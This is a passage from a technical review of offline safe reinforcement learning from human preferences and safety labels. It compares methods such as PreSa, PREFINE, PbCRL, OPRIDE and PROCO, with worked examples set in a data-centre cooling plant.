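They support this with a constructed example. A corridor has $T$ steps, and at each step the learner can take a safe action or a risky one that costs 1. The budget is zero. A fifth of the recorded trajectories are safe throughout, and the others take the safe action 70 per cent of the time, so 76 per cent of all recorded actions are safe. If safe actions get $W$ times the weight of risky ones, the clone acts safely at each step with probability

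$$p=\frac{0.76\,W}{0.76\,W+0.24}.$$

For $W=20$ this is 0.984, so the chance of completing 240 steps without a risky action is only 2 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require a $W$ of nearly 1,500, and the required $W$ grows in proportion to the length of the corridor. Cloning only the fully safe trajectories gives a perfectly safe policy at any length.

The example's result depends on a budget that allows no cost. With $W=20$, the expected cost over 240 steps is 3.7, which would be well within the cooling plant's budget of 20. The comparison also assumes that someone can identify the safe trajectories. All trajectories in the corridor pass through the same states, so Haroon and Fleming's score, which ignores actions, would give them all the same value.

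The measurements only partly support the claim that reweighting fails. On the nine tasks in this analysis, reweighting with the learned values stayed within budget on seven, and certified safety curation did so on eight. The methods differed more in reward. Curation's reward was higher on the half-cheetah (2,124 against 544) and the hopper (998 against 76), but reweighting's was higher on PointGoal1 (13.7 against 7.2). The clearest evidence against reweighting comes from the two harder goal tasks, CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, where none of nine settings met the budget.

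Burnwal and colleagues found no such problem in SafeMIL. Weighting each transition by $1-\hat c(s,a)$ instead of weighting whole trajectories gave similar safety and reward on both tasks they tried, the speed-limited swimmer and PointGoal1. Haroon and Fleming also got reweighted policies within budget on these tasks, so the two groups' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

The tests also differ in their data. SafeMIL's pool held only very low-cost and very high-cost trajectories, with mean costs of 10 and 167 on the swimmer, while Haroon and Fleming used the full pools, which include the trajectories in between. When nearly every trajectory is clearly good or bad, weighting its transitions one at a time may give nearly the same result as weighting it as a whole. SafeMIL's weights also depend on the action, while Haroon and Fleming's values depend only on states. This difference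 probably matters less, because Haroon and Fleming tried an action-dependent value based on full cost labels and still exceeded the budget on PointGoal1 and both harder goal tasks.

Running SafeMIL's two weighting schemes on CarGoal2 and PointGoal2, with full pools, would do much to settle the question. Testing OSIL on the same pools would also help. Burnwal and colleagues use OSIL's step-by-step cost model directly in training the policy. Haroon and Fleming distrust this kind of use, but they did not include OSIL in their comparison.

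Selection has a practical advantage over weighting for an engineer who wants a certificate, because the test counts members of a set. Weighting those members quickly weakens the guarantee that the count provides. If a quarter of the selected trajectories are unsafe and the weights range from $1/e$ to $e$, the unsafe trajectories could carry up to 71 per cent of the total weight.

### Judgments that came from a formula

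In these experiments, the benchmark's cost function replaced the expert. Haroon and Fleming also used it to choose which segments to compare, drawing them from trajectories in the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the pool and skipping ties. An engineer with an unlabelled log cannot select segments this way. If the operator compared clips from randomly chosen episodes, and 2 per cent of episodes were unsafe, only about 40 of 1,000 comparisons would involve an unsafe episode, and many clips from those episodes would miss the dangerous minutes. The engineer would need some earlier signal, such as alarms or the incident book, to find pairs worth comparing.

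Mistakes in the comparisons do little harm to the guarantee. When Haroon and Fleming reversed up to 30 per cent of them, the selections got worse, but the rate of false certificates never went above 10 per cent. Mistakes in the 200 yes-or-no labels are more dangerous because the test assumes those labels are correct. Suppose 30 per cent of the top group is unsafe, which is over the limit. With correct labels, the group passes the test about 3 per cent of the time. If the operator misses a third of the unsafe episodes, the group appears to be 20 per cent unsafe and passes 26 per cent of the time. Two operators could independently judge some of the same episodes to measure how often this happens, but fewer episodes would then be labelled.

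The certificate also covers only the recorded episodes, so it does not carry over to a plant that has since changed.

### Clean data and an unsafe policy

Even a correct certificate does not directly show whether the policy is safe. For the swimmer, the method issued no certificate and used its fallback selection, of which 14.5 per cent was unsafe according to the true costs. This was well within the 25 per cent limit, but the policies trained on that selection had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20, with large differences between the five training runs.

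Unsafe examples cannot be the main cause of the high cost, because the cost was still 36.8 when Haroon and Fleming cloned only the swimmer trajectories that were truly safe. A larger selection, based on the plain estimate of the safe share instead of its lower bound, reduced the cost to 14.6. They conclude that the cautious fallback had removed data that the clone needed.

A clone makes small errors, which take it to states that the selection covers poorly, where it makes larger ones. The standard bound for imitation has the form

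$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi_S)+2T^2c_{\max}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_S$ is the behaviour in the selected data, $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the clone's choice of actions differs from that behaviour on average. Over the cooling plant's 240 steps, keeping the extra cost below 10 dangerous minutes would require an $\epsilon$ below 0.00009, or roughly one different action in 11,500. No engineer could count on that, and Haroon and Fleming agree that the bound is too loose to certify anything in practice.

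Data with many unsafe trajectories can also produce a safe policy. On CarRun, a task from a second set of simulations, 54 per cent of the trajectories exceeded the cost budget of 10, but a policy cloned from the entire pool had an average cost of 0.7. Cleaner data tended to produce safer policies, but across 235 selections, the share of unsafe trajectories explained only 41 per cent of the variation in the policies' costs within each task.

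A selection can also be clean because it leaves out the difficult situations. On DroneRun, also from the second set, the curated policy had zero cost, but its reward fell from 383 to 42. Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that their method cannot detect this kind of collapse. The cooling plant would be especially vulnerable to it because the score is an average over states, which include the weather and the server load. The top 15 per cent could therefore consist largely of cool nights with idle servers, and a policy trained on those would have few examples of how to act on a hot afternoon. The engineers could reduce the problem by ranking episodes within bands of similar weather and load and keeping the best of each band. The guarantee would still hold for the combined selection if they fixed the bands before drawing the sample.

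The only direct check is to run the finished policy. Haroon and Fleming ran 2,000 new simulated episodes for each policy and could then certify that the expected cost was within budget on ten of the 15 tasks. In the cooling plant, 2,000 four-hour episodes would take 333 days. A limit on the share of unsafe episodes takes fewer episodes to establish. If the first 45 were all safe and independent of one another, that share would be below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence, but consecutive afternoons in one heatwave are hardly independent. Those 45 episodes would take seven and a half days, and an unproven policy would be cooling the hall throughout.

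## Training the policy directly on human judgments

Most of the methods so far learn a model from the operator's answers and use it to train the policy, and small errors in such a model can add up. If a cost model underestimates the danger by 0.1 per minute, it misses 24 dangerous minutes in a four-hour episode, more than the cooling plant's budget of 20. Gong and colleagues argue that this is why Safe RLHF, a method from chatbot training, transfers badly to control. Safe RLHF learns a reward model and a cost model from human feedback and then optimises a policy against both. It treats a chatbot's answer as a single decision, whereas a controller makes hundreds in a row, each of which depends on the last. Their alternative, PreSa (preference and safety alignment), uses the judgments directly in the policy's training loss.

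### A preference loss without a reward model

PreSa builds on contrastive preference learning, which Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2024. The usual Bradley-Terry loss compares the total rewards of two clips. Contrastive preference learning compares their total advantages, where the advantage of an action measures how good it is relative to what the best policy usually achieves from the same state. If the best policy $\pi^*$ is the one that earns the most reward while staying close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its advantages have a simple form:

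$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} .$$

The policy's own probabilities can therefore take the place of a reward model. Training replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained, adds up the log ratios over each clip, and minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}}=\log\big(1+e^{-(A(\sigma^+)-A(\sigma^-))}\big),\qquad A(\sigma)=\alpha\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

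PreSa's policies have a fixed variance, and its code uses the negative squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one as the log probability. Suppose the reference policy would run the cooling plant's fans at 0.6 of full speed and the new policy at 0.8. The operators ran them for half an hour at 0.9 in clip A and at 0.4 in clip B. Each minute of clip A has a log ratio of 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08, and each minute of clip B has 0.2² − 0.4² = −0.12. Summing over the 30 minutes and multiplying by the published $\alpha$ of 0.2 gives scores of 0.48 for clip A and −0.72 for clip B. If the operator judges clip B better because it uses less electricity, the loss is 1.46, and training lowers the new policy's fan speed.

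### Adding the safety labels

Clip B may also have let the hall overheat. PreSa gives each clip a safety label $y$, which is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, and computes

$$p(\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi(\sigma)-z)}},\qquad \psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $z$ is the average of $\psi$ over all clips. The value of $p$ is high when the policy favours the actions in safe clips and avoids those in unsafe ones. With $\beta=1$, clip A scores 2.4 and clip B −3.6. If these were the only clips, $z$ would be −0.6, and with A labelled safe and B unsafe, $p$ would be 0.953 for both.

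PreSa requires the average of $p$ to be at least $\delta$, which is 0.95 or 0.9 in the experiments, and adds this requirement to the preference loss with a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$:

$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+\nu\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,(\delta-p(\sigma))\big].$$

The weights $w(y)$ correct for an imbalance between safe and unsafe clips. The multiplier rises while the average is below $\delta$ and falls while it is above. In the example, the average just meets the requirement, so the preference for cheaper cooling gains influence until the fans are as slow as the safety labels allow.

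The constraint limits how badly the policy's probabilities classify the recorded clips, not the expected cost. The budget of 20 dangerous minutes affects training only through the operator's labels. The engineers would have to choose $\delta$ without trials on the plant, and the choice affects the cost. On the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, the average normalised cost (where 1 is the limit) fell from 2.54 with $\delta$ at 0.55 to 1.68 at 0.85 and 0.81 at 0.95.

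Gong and colleagues also prove that the average of $p$ on the labelled clips is close to its true average, with an error that shrinks as the number of clips grows. They conclude that a policy which passes this test will, with high confidence, stay safe in operation. This does not follow, because the theorem covers only new clips drawn from the same source as the labelled ones, which in a plant means more clips of the operators at work. A policy that runs the fans differently will reach other states, which the theorem does not cover.

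### The role of the unlabelled log

PreSa spends the first 30 per cent of training on behaviour cloning, using all the segments, safe and unsafe, to obtain its reference policy. This step needs no labels, so the engineers could use the whole year's log for it, but only judged clips enter the two losses. PreSa has no model of what happens after an action, so the year's 26 or so chiller trips would affect the policy only through the actions the operators took around them. Methods that fill in pseudo-labels make more use of the same records because they also learn the consequences of actions from them.

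### PreSa on 38 simulated tasks

For each DSRL task, Gong and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of segments and computed the preferences and the 20,000 safety labels from the benchmark's rewards and costs. The table shows, for each method, the number of tasks on which they reported an average cost below the limit.

| Method | Information about safety | Safe tasks out of 38 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
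| Cloning all data | None | 7 | 0.46 |
| Cloning safe segments | A label on each segment | 21 | 0.34 |
| Cloning safe trajectories | A label on each trajectory | 31 | 0.33 |
| CDT | The cost of every step | 21 | 0.53 |
| Safe RLHF with CDT | A cost model learned from judgments | 11 | 0.37 |
| PreSa | A label on each segment | 31 | 0.30 |

PreSa clearly outperformed the version of Safe RLHF it was compared with. The gap is weaker evidence against learned models than it seems, because that version uses CDT as its learner, and CDT was safe on only 21 tasks even with the true costs. Burnwal and colleagues' experiments support learned models, since OSIL did almost as well with a learned cost as with the true one on the speed-limit tasks.

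The paper's main results cover only ten of the 21 SafetyGymnasium tasks and look better than the full set. PreSa's average cost is 0.78 on those ten tasks but rises to 1.23 over all 21, mostly because of the half-cheetah (4.11) and the hopper (5.89).

Cloning the safe trajectories did as well as PreSa and needed fewer human judgments. DSRL has about 2,000 trajectories per task, a tenth of the number of segments that PreSa's labels cover. In the cooling plant, the operator would spend 167 hours on comparisons, and 20,000 safety labels at ten seconds each would raise her total to 222 hours. She could judge every episode of the year in 182.5 hours.

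PreSa therefore makes sense only if it works with far fewer labels. With 500 pairs, or about 11 hours of labelling, it was safe on six of the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, compared with seven for 10,000 pairs and two for 100. However, in the four tasks for which the researchers give figures, 35 to 83 per cent of the segments were unsafe, a far larger share than random clips from the plant would contain.

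Errors in the safety labels harmed safety more than errors in the preferences. On four tasks, reversing 30 per cent of the preferences left every policy safe but cut the reward on one task from 0.54 to 0.18. Reversing 30 per cent of the safety labels pushed two of the four policies over the safety limit. An operator short of time should therefore take more care over the yes-or-no safety labels than over the preferences.

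### PreSa with human judges

Gong and colleagues also collected human judgments for two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. The labellers gave task preferences, safety labels and overall preferences in separate rounds, so that one answer would not influence another. The paper does not state how many labels were collected. People then judged drives by the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each policy.

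Raters judged 87 per cent of PreSa's drives safe at the intersection and 83 per cent on the U-turn, compared with 70 and 55 per cent for Safe RLHF. A policy trained only on the overall preferences reached 80 and 73 per cent. The percentages are consistent with 30 drives per method on each task, which would put PreSa ahead of this simpler policy by two drives at the intersection and three on the U-turn. Differences that small could easily be chance. Across both tasks, about one PreSa drive in seven was still rated unsafe.

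### Repairing a policy that already works

A plant with a capable but careless controller may not need to train a new one. Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, fine-tune an existing policy on 100 low-cost and 20 high-cost trajectories. They adapt direct preference optimisation, a common way to fine-tune language models, which needs a better and a worse response to the same prompt. A log rarely contains two different actions in exactly the same state, so PREFINE makes up the missing one. At each state of a safe trajectory, the recorded action counts as the better one, $a^+$, and an action sampled from the current policy as the worse one, $a^-$. In unsafe trajectories the roles are reversed. The loss is

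$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta\Delta}\big)-\lambda\log\pi(a^+\mid s),\qquad \Delta=\log\frac{\pi(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-\mid s)},$$

where the $\lambda$ term, ordinary cloning, applies only to safe trajectories. Without it, the policy quickly forgot how to do its task.

Nobody has judged the sampled actions, and many of the resulting comparisons are wrong. Verma and colleagues found that the share of comparisons with contradictory cost labels fell during training from about 70 to 62 per cent on the half-cheetah and from 54 to 38 per cent on the walker. They rely on the cloning term to limit the effect of these errors.

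The results on 12 DSRL tasks are good all the same. These are averages of the reported figures:

| Policy | Reward | Normalised cost | Safe tasks out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Cloning the 100 safe trajectories | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| SafeDICE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

The reward fell by a quarter on average, and from 0.95 to 0.41 on one task, although Verma and colleagues describe it as staying at expert level. They sorted the trajectories by the simulator's costs and rewards rather than by human judgments. The numbers of trajectories they used would suit the cooling plant better than PreSa's. The operator could judge 120 episodes in ten hours, although her incident book lists only a dozen unsafe ones. If the plant's night controller is a set of fixed rules, the engineers would first have to clone it from the log, because PREFINE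 needs a policy it can adjust by gradient descent.

### Whether comparisons can convey severity

Suppose one episode in the plant had 25 dangerous minutes and another had 200. The operator compares each with a quiet night and gives the same answer both times. A Bradley-Terry model can still assign the two episodes very different scores, but her answers provide almost no evidence that the scores should differ.

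The loss for a correctly predicted comparison with a score gap of $\Delta$ is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. For a gap of 5 it is 0.0067, and for a gap of 50 it is practically zero. Over 100 such comparisons, the larger gap lowers the total loss by only 0.67, so the answers are about twice as likely under a gap of 50 as under a gap of 5. Making them 20 times as likely would take about 450 comparisons, all with the same answer.

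This model estimates the size of the gap between two clips from how often the operator's answers are inconsistent. A gap of 5 implies that she picks the wrong clip about once in 150 times, and a gap of 1 about once in four. If she is perfectly consistent, her answers reveal only the order of the clips. Engineers could build a scale from many clips of intermediate severity, each hard to tell from the next, but a well-run plant has few of those. Even then, the scale would measure how easily she can tell clips apart, which need not match the difference in harm.

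Severity can also affect an episode's score through duration, because the score is a sum over the episode's minutes. If the model learns from comparisons between short clips that a certain state is dangerous, 200 minutes in that state will count eight times as much as 25 minutes. This captures how long the danger lasted but not how bad each minute was.

### Correcting for rare, severe episodes

A constraint on average cost needs these magnitudes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out that one violation often leads to others, as when a robot hits an obstacle and stays stuck among hazards. The true costs are then heavy-tailed, with a few episodes far worse than the rest. They find that a Bradley-Terry model tends to spread its estimates more symmetrically, underestimates the average cost, and lets the policy exceed the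 cost limit.

Their method, PbCRL, learns a cost $\hat C$ for each trajectory with the limit fixed at zero. Besides comparisons, it uses yes-or-no labels, which it treats as comparisons with an imaginary trajectory exactly at the limit. The loss for an unsafe trajectory would normally be $\log(1+e^{-\hat C})$. PbCRL changes it to

$$\log\big(1+e^{-(\hat C-\delta)}\big),$$

where $\delta$, now the width of a "dead zone" above the limit, is 1 at the start. An unsafe trajectory with an estimated cost of 1 then gets an upward push of 0.50 per training step instead of 0.27. Another term in the loss rewards variation in the estimated costs, which gives the policy a clearer signal.

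Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives the learned distribution a heavier right tail, meaning only that high estimates become more common. Adding the same constant to the cost of every unsafe trajectory would also satisfy the theorem. A trajectory with 25 dangerous minutes gets the same label as one with 200, so the dead zone cannot distinguish them. The method later adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share. This adjustment also uses only how many trajectories are unsafe, not how severe their violations are.

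It still worked well in simulation. The table gives the return and the true cost on three navigation tasks. RLSF is an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost for each state.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 5.8 / 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 |
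| Button, 40 | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | 9.0 / 50.8 | −2.0 / 4.3 |

PbCRL also stayed within the limit on three locomotion tasks, where the standard model exceeded it on two. On the button task, the standard cost model was slightly more accurate than PbCRL's, at 82 against 80 per cent, but the policy trained with it exceeded the limit by a quarter. Checking the model's accuracy on held-out judgments would not have revealed this problem. In all these tasks, each collision or step above the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, so severity is a count that a sum over steps can recover. The tests do not show how PbCRL would perform when some minutes are more dangerous than others.

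The training procedure is a bigger obstacle for an engineer who has only logged data. PbCRL's policy learns by acting in the simulator, and 2,000 of the method's 20,000 queries concern trajectories that the policy has just produced. When Li and colleagues left out this later round of labels, the costs rose to 22.7 on the goal task and 37.5 on the push task, both over the limit. The benchmark's cost function supplied all the labels for the control tasks. Li and colleagues used human labels only in a small experiment on a language model, and they name their assumption of consistent, error-free feedback as a limitation.

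### One answer for a whole episode

RLSF's poor returns illustrate the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which steps caused an unsafe label. On the goal task, RLSF estimated its policy's cost at about 90, when the true cost was 8. Li and colleagues attribute the overestimate to feedback on long segments. If an unsafe label on a four-hour episode applied to every minute, an episode with 30 dangerous minutes would count as having 240. Comparisons with safe episodes correct part of this error. Shorter clips correct more of it, but the operator has to label more of them.

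Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out what the missing detail costs in general. In their basic setting each trajectory has a single label, which equals its total reward on average. Their algorithm finds step rewards whose sums fit these labels and then optimises a policy pessimistically. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy's return, it needs on the order of

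$$\frac{H^4\,C}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ the concentrability coefficient of the best policy. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the requirement by 16, or by four if the permitted error doubles as well. Compared with a reward at every step, this is one additional factor of $H$. Ren and Xie prove that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, even with two actions and perfectly predictable transitions.

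The same dependence on $H$ and $C$ holds for preferences between trajectories, apart from constants that come from the preference model. Those constants are probably large when one trajectory is clearly better in most comparisons, since such comparisons reveal little about how much better it is. The result also weakens the argument for skipping the reward model, because an algorithm that learns one achieves the best possible rate for total-reward labels.

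A label that means "every step succeeded", such as a safety label with a budget of zero, is much harder to learn from. Ren and Xie show that any offline method may then need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories. For example, in a log of random attempts to open a combination lock with 20 two-position dials, only about one attempt in a million succeeds, and the failures do not show which dials were wrong.

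The cooling plant is in a better position because its operators nearly always succeed. When the operator labels an episode safe under a zero budget, all 240 of its minutes can be labelled safe too. The unsafe episodes are harder to label, but she could mark the minutes that worried her. There were only 44 of these episodes in the year, so this would take little extra time.

### Choosing which clips to compare

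Random pairs waste much of an expert's time. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, choose each pair by the disagreement between several value functions, trained with different reward models that all fit the answers so far. The next question is the pair of trajectories that maximises

$$\big|\,(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1))-(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\,\big| .$$

If one model values two episodes at 8 and 5 and another values them at 5 and 6, the difference between the episodes is 3 under the first model and −1 under the second. The models therefore disagree by 4, and the operator's answer will favour one of them. If the second model simply values both episodes 2 points lower than the first, the disagreement is 0 and the answer would not help choose between the models. Earlier methods chose questions based on disagreement about rewards, which can lead to questions about states that a good policy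 never visits.

The severity calculation shows a weakness in this criterion. Suppose one model puts the first episode of a pair ahead by 50 points and another puts it ahead by 5. The criterion scores this pair 45, but scores a pair only 10 if one model puts the first episode ahead by 5 and the other puts the second ahead by 5. Both models predict the same answer for the higher-scoring pair with near certainty, so asking about it would provide almost no information, while asking about the other pair would settle a disagreement.

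After the operator answers its questions, OPRIDE uses the learned reward to label the whole log and trains an ordinary offline learner. It lowers the discount factor where the value functions disagree most, so that the learner relies less on uncertain long-term estimates. Yang and colleagues report strong results on simulated manipulation tasks with as few as ten queries, which would take the operator ten minutes. OPRIDE optimises reward and has no safety constraint. To be used for safety, it would first need some unsafe examples, because models trained without them may all predict that a near miss was harmless. The clips it selects are also not a random sample, so the operator's answers could not support a certificate like Haroon and Fleming's.

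### Answers from a machine

Letting a general-purpose AI model answer in the operator's place also saves her time. In the language-model experiment, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which responses were more harmless. PbCRL won 82 per cent of its comparisons, and Safe RLHF won 77 per cent. Because a model made these judgments, the win rates are only as reliable as its agreement with people.

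A vision-language model could in principle label all 2,190 episodes from the same temperature plots the operator uses. The engineers would have to check its labels against hers, especially on the unsafe episodes. Her random sample of 200 would contain about four of those. Even if the model recognised all four, it could still be missing up to 44 per cent of unsafe episodes, at 90 per cent confidence. If it also recognised the dozen from the incident book, that figure would fall to 13 per cent, provided that the recorded incidents resemble the unrecorded ones.

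## Supplying the safety knowledge that logs lack

People and models can label only what a log contains, which could be an objection to every method so far. Suppose the hall in the cooling plant never went above 30 °C all year. The episodes the operator labelled unsafe show what worries her, but any judgment she could give about that year is consistent with the servers starting to shut down at 31 °C or at 38 °C. More labels would not help, just as they would not for slow fans in a warm hall. A policy that saves electricity may let the hall go above 30 °C, because a warmer hall is cheaper to run. The server manufacturer's data sheet would give the temperature at which the servers start to shut down.

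### How much a clean record proves

The sceptic can also put a number on the evidence in a record without failures. As with a certified selection in which the expert finds nothing unsafe, the 95 per cent upper bound is the largest failure probability $p$ that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of $n$ clean episodes, if the episodes are independent:

$$p \le 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, 1,000 episodes without failure give an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the chance of failure per episode, or about one failure a year at one episode a day. The cooling plant runs six episodes a day, so a year without failure, or 2,190 episodes, gives a bound of 0.14 per cent per episode, or three failures a year. The yearly bound is the same however the engineers divide the year into episodes. To show that failures happen less than once in ten years, they would need thirty years without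 failure on an unchanged plant.

The bound also covers only the behaviour policy. A new policy that stays close to the operators' behaviour will have a similar safety record if "close" is defined strictly enough. Suppose the new policy never makes any action more than 1.01 times as likely as the operators did. Over 240 steps, a trajectory can then be up to $1.01^{240}$, or about 11, times as likely as before, and the bound rises from 0.3 to 3.3 per cent. With a ratio of 1.1, the factor is nearly nine billion and the bound is too large to be informative.

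### Generating failures that nobody recorded

A controller that knows the limit may still be unable to stay below it. Suppose the data sheet gives a limit of 32 °C, and the chiller trips when the hall is at 30 °C. Even with the fans at full speed, the hall then warms by 0.3 degrees a minute and reaches the limit in under seven minutes, while the chiller needs ten to restart. When the chiller trips, the hall is still within its limit, but no action can keep it there. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible. They argue that when the data contains no violations, existing methods treat these states as just as safe as any others.

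Their method, PROCO, works in four steps:

1. A large language model reads a plain-English description of the measurements and the safety rule, and writes a short program that marks each state as safe or unsafe. The prompt asks for extra caution, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.
2. PROCO tests the program on data. It should flag all of 100 known unsafe samples, and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe ones. If it doesn't, the language model gets the result as feedback and tries again, up to ten times.
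3. Several neural networks learn from the log to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates the policy's actions with some random noise added, and keeps the simulated steps that lead to a flagged state.
4. A value function learns from the recorded and simulated steps which states are infeasible, and an existing offline learner uses it to train the policy.

In one task, a robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The first program flagged only 2 per cent of the safe data, and the second flagged 40 per cent. The third, which set the threshold at 0.45 metres, became the cost function.

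For the value function, let $h(s)$ be 1 in a flagged state and −1 elsewhere. The value of an action is then

$$Q_h(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}\,\min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $\hat T(s,a)$ is the set of next states that the networks predict. The formula assumes the worst of these predictions and the best available action afterwards. A state is feasible if its best action has a value of zero or less. If a violation is unavoidable within $t$ steps, the value is at least $-1+2\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this stays positive for up to 68 steps, so in the plant the warning could come more than an hour ahead.

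Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing learners and tested it on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They first removed the unsafe data, setting aside 100 unsafe samples per task for step 2. A cost of 1 means ten violating steps per episode, which they treat as the limit.

| Learner | Reward alone | Cost alone | Safe tasks alone | Reward with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
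| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

Costs fell a great deal, but so did rewards. Several of the safe policies earned almost no reward. With CAPS, for example, the half-cheetah had zero cost and zero reward. The formal goal was also zero violations, and an average cost of 0.60 still means six violations per episode.

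Plain cloning of the same data kept none of the 17 tasks within the limit, although cloning safe trajectories was one of the safest methods on DSRL. The choice of data may explain the difference. Xue and colleagues say that they preserved "diverse feasibility levels" in the data, which suggests that they removed the unsafe steps but kept the ones leading up to them. If so, the clone learned how to approach an accident. Cloning only whole trajectories without a violation would have been a fairer test of relying on logs alone. It would also have been closer to a real plant, because an uninterrupted log without failures contains no infeasible states. Such states remain only where someone cut an episode short, for instance by stopping a robot just before a collision.

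PROCO depends heavily on its written rule and on checking that rule. Without feedback to the language model, the FISOR version had an average cost of 1.45 and was safe on only eight tasks. With up to ten rounds of feedback, its average cost was 0.60 and it was safe on 15 tasks. DeepSeek R1 also led to less safe policies than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cooling plant's operator could easily supply the rule, including her objection to compressors that restart too soon. Once she had found her 44 or so unsafe episodes, she could probably also get 100 unsafe minutes from them to test the rule on.

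### When to trust simulated steps outside the data

The networks in step 3 learn from safe data and then have to predict how things go wrong. Xue and colleagues first assume that the true next state is always among the predictions, and concede that this rarely holds. They then allow for an error. Let $\delta$ be the largest average error per step, measured as the share of probability that a network puts on the wrong next states. For an infeasible state that leads to a violation after $t$ steps, their lower bound on the value becomes

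$$-1+2\gamma^t(1-t\delta).$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.88 one step before the violation and −0.10 ten steps before, where the infeasible state may be mistaken for a feasible one. The bound therefore guarantees a warning up to nine steps ahead. This is optimistic, because Xue and colleagues measure the error as a KL divergence, so the formula should contain $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ instead of $\delta$. With this correction, a divergence of 0.05 guarantees a warning only up to three steps ahead.

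For this reason, PROCO simulates only one step at a time. A single step is more useful because the written rule is extra cautious, so the states it flags are closer to the recorded ones. The value function then propagates the warning to earlier states through real transitions. Longer simulations made little difference on the speed-limit tasks, where the networks predict well, but led to less safe policies on the navigation tasks.

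Xue and colleagues also prove that, whatever the model's error, PROCO cannot make a recorded state that looked infeasible look feasible. Their own results contradict their conclusion that adding PROCO never makes a policy less safe. When they added it to LSPC, the cost rose from 2.19 to 5.86 on the hopper and from 0.00 to 2.08 on the walker. The theorem covers only the feasibility estimates, and a policy that avoids one state must go to another, which may be less safe.

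No test on recorded data can measure $\delta$ where it matters most. In the cooling plant, all the networks would be trained on a log with no record of slow fans in a warm hall, so their predictions could agree and all be wrong. Physics gives a better estimate here. If the servers give off 500 kilowatts and the hall stores 50 megajoules per degree, the temperature rises by 0.6 degrees a minute without cooling. If slow fans remove two thirds of that heat, it rises by 0.2 degrees a minute, and a hall at 28 °C reaches the limit in 20 minutes. The engineers could check this rate in a supervised trial of a few minutes, with a spare chiller ready.

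### Safety filters and barrier functions

Safety knowledge can also go into a safety filter, which changes the policy's action only when necessary. Many filters rely on a control barrier function $B(x)$, which is positive or zero in the states that count as safe and negative elsewhere. The plant's equations must have the form $\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u$, where $x$ is the state and $u$ the action. For every state in the region of interest, there must be an available action with

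$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\kappa(B(x))\ge 0 .$$

The first term is the rate at which $B$ changes, and $\kappa$ is an increasing function with $\kappa(0)=0$. The condition lets the safety margin shrink, but the maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller and is zero when the margin is zero. A system that starts in the safe region and always obeys this condition never leaves that region. Among the actions that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposed action. This is an optimisation problem small enough to solve at every step.

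In the cooling plant, $B$ could be the number of degrees the hall is below 32 °C, with $\kappa(B)=0.1B$. If the hall warms by $0.6-u$ degrees a minute at fan speed $u$, the condition becomes $u\ge 0.6-0.1B$. At 30 °C the fans must run at 0.4 of full speed or more, so the filter raises a proposed speed of 0.3 to 0.4 and leaves a proposed speed of 0.7 unchanged. At 32 °C the minimum is 0.6.

After the chiller trips, however, the hall warms by $0.6-0.3u$ degrees a minute. At 30 °C the condition would require a fan speed of 1.33, which is more than the fan can deliver. The number of degrees below the limit is therefore not a valid barrier function for this plant. A valid one would have to include the state of the chiller and treat any temperature above 29 °C as unrecoverable when the restart is ten minutes away. Finding such functions by hand is difficult in systems with many variables, so researchers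 try to learn them.

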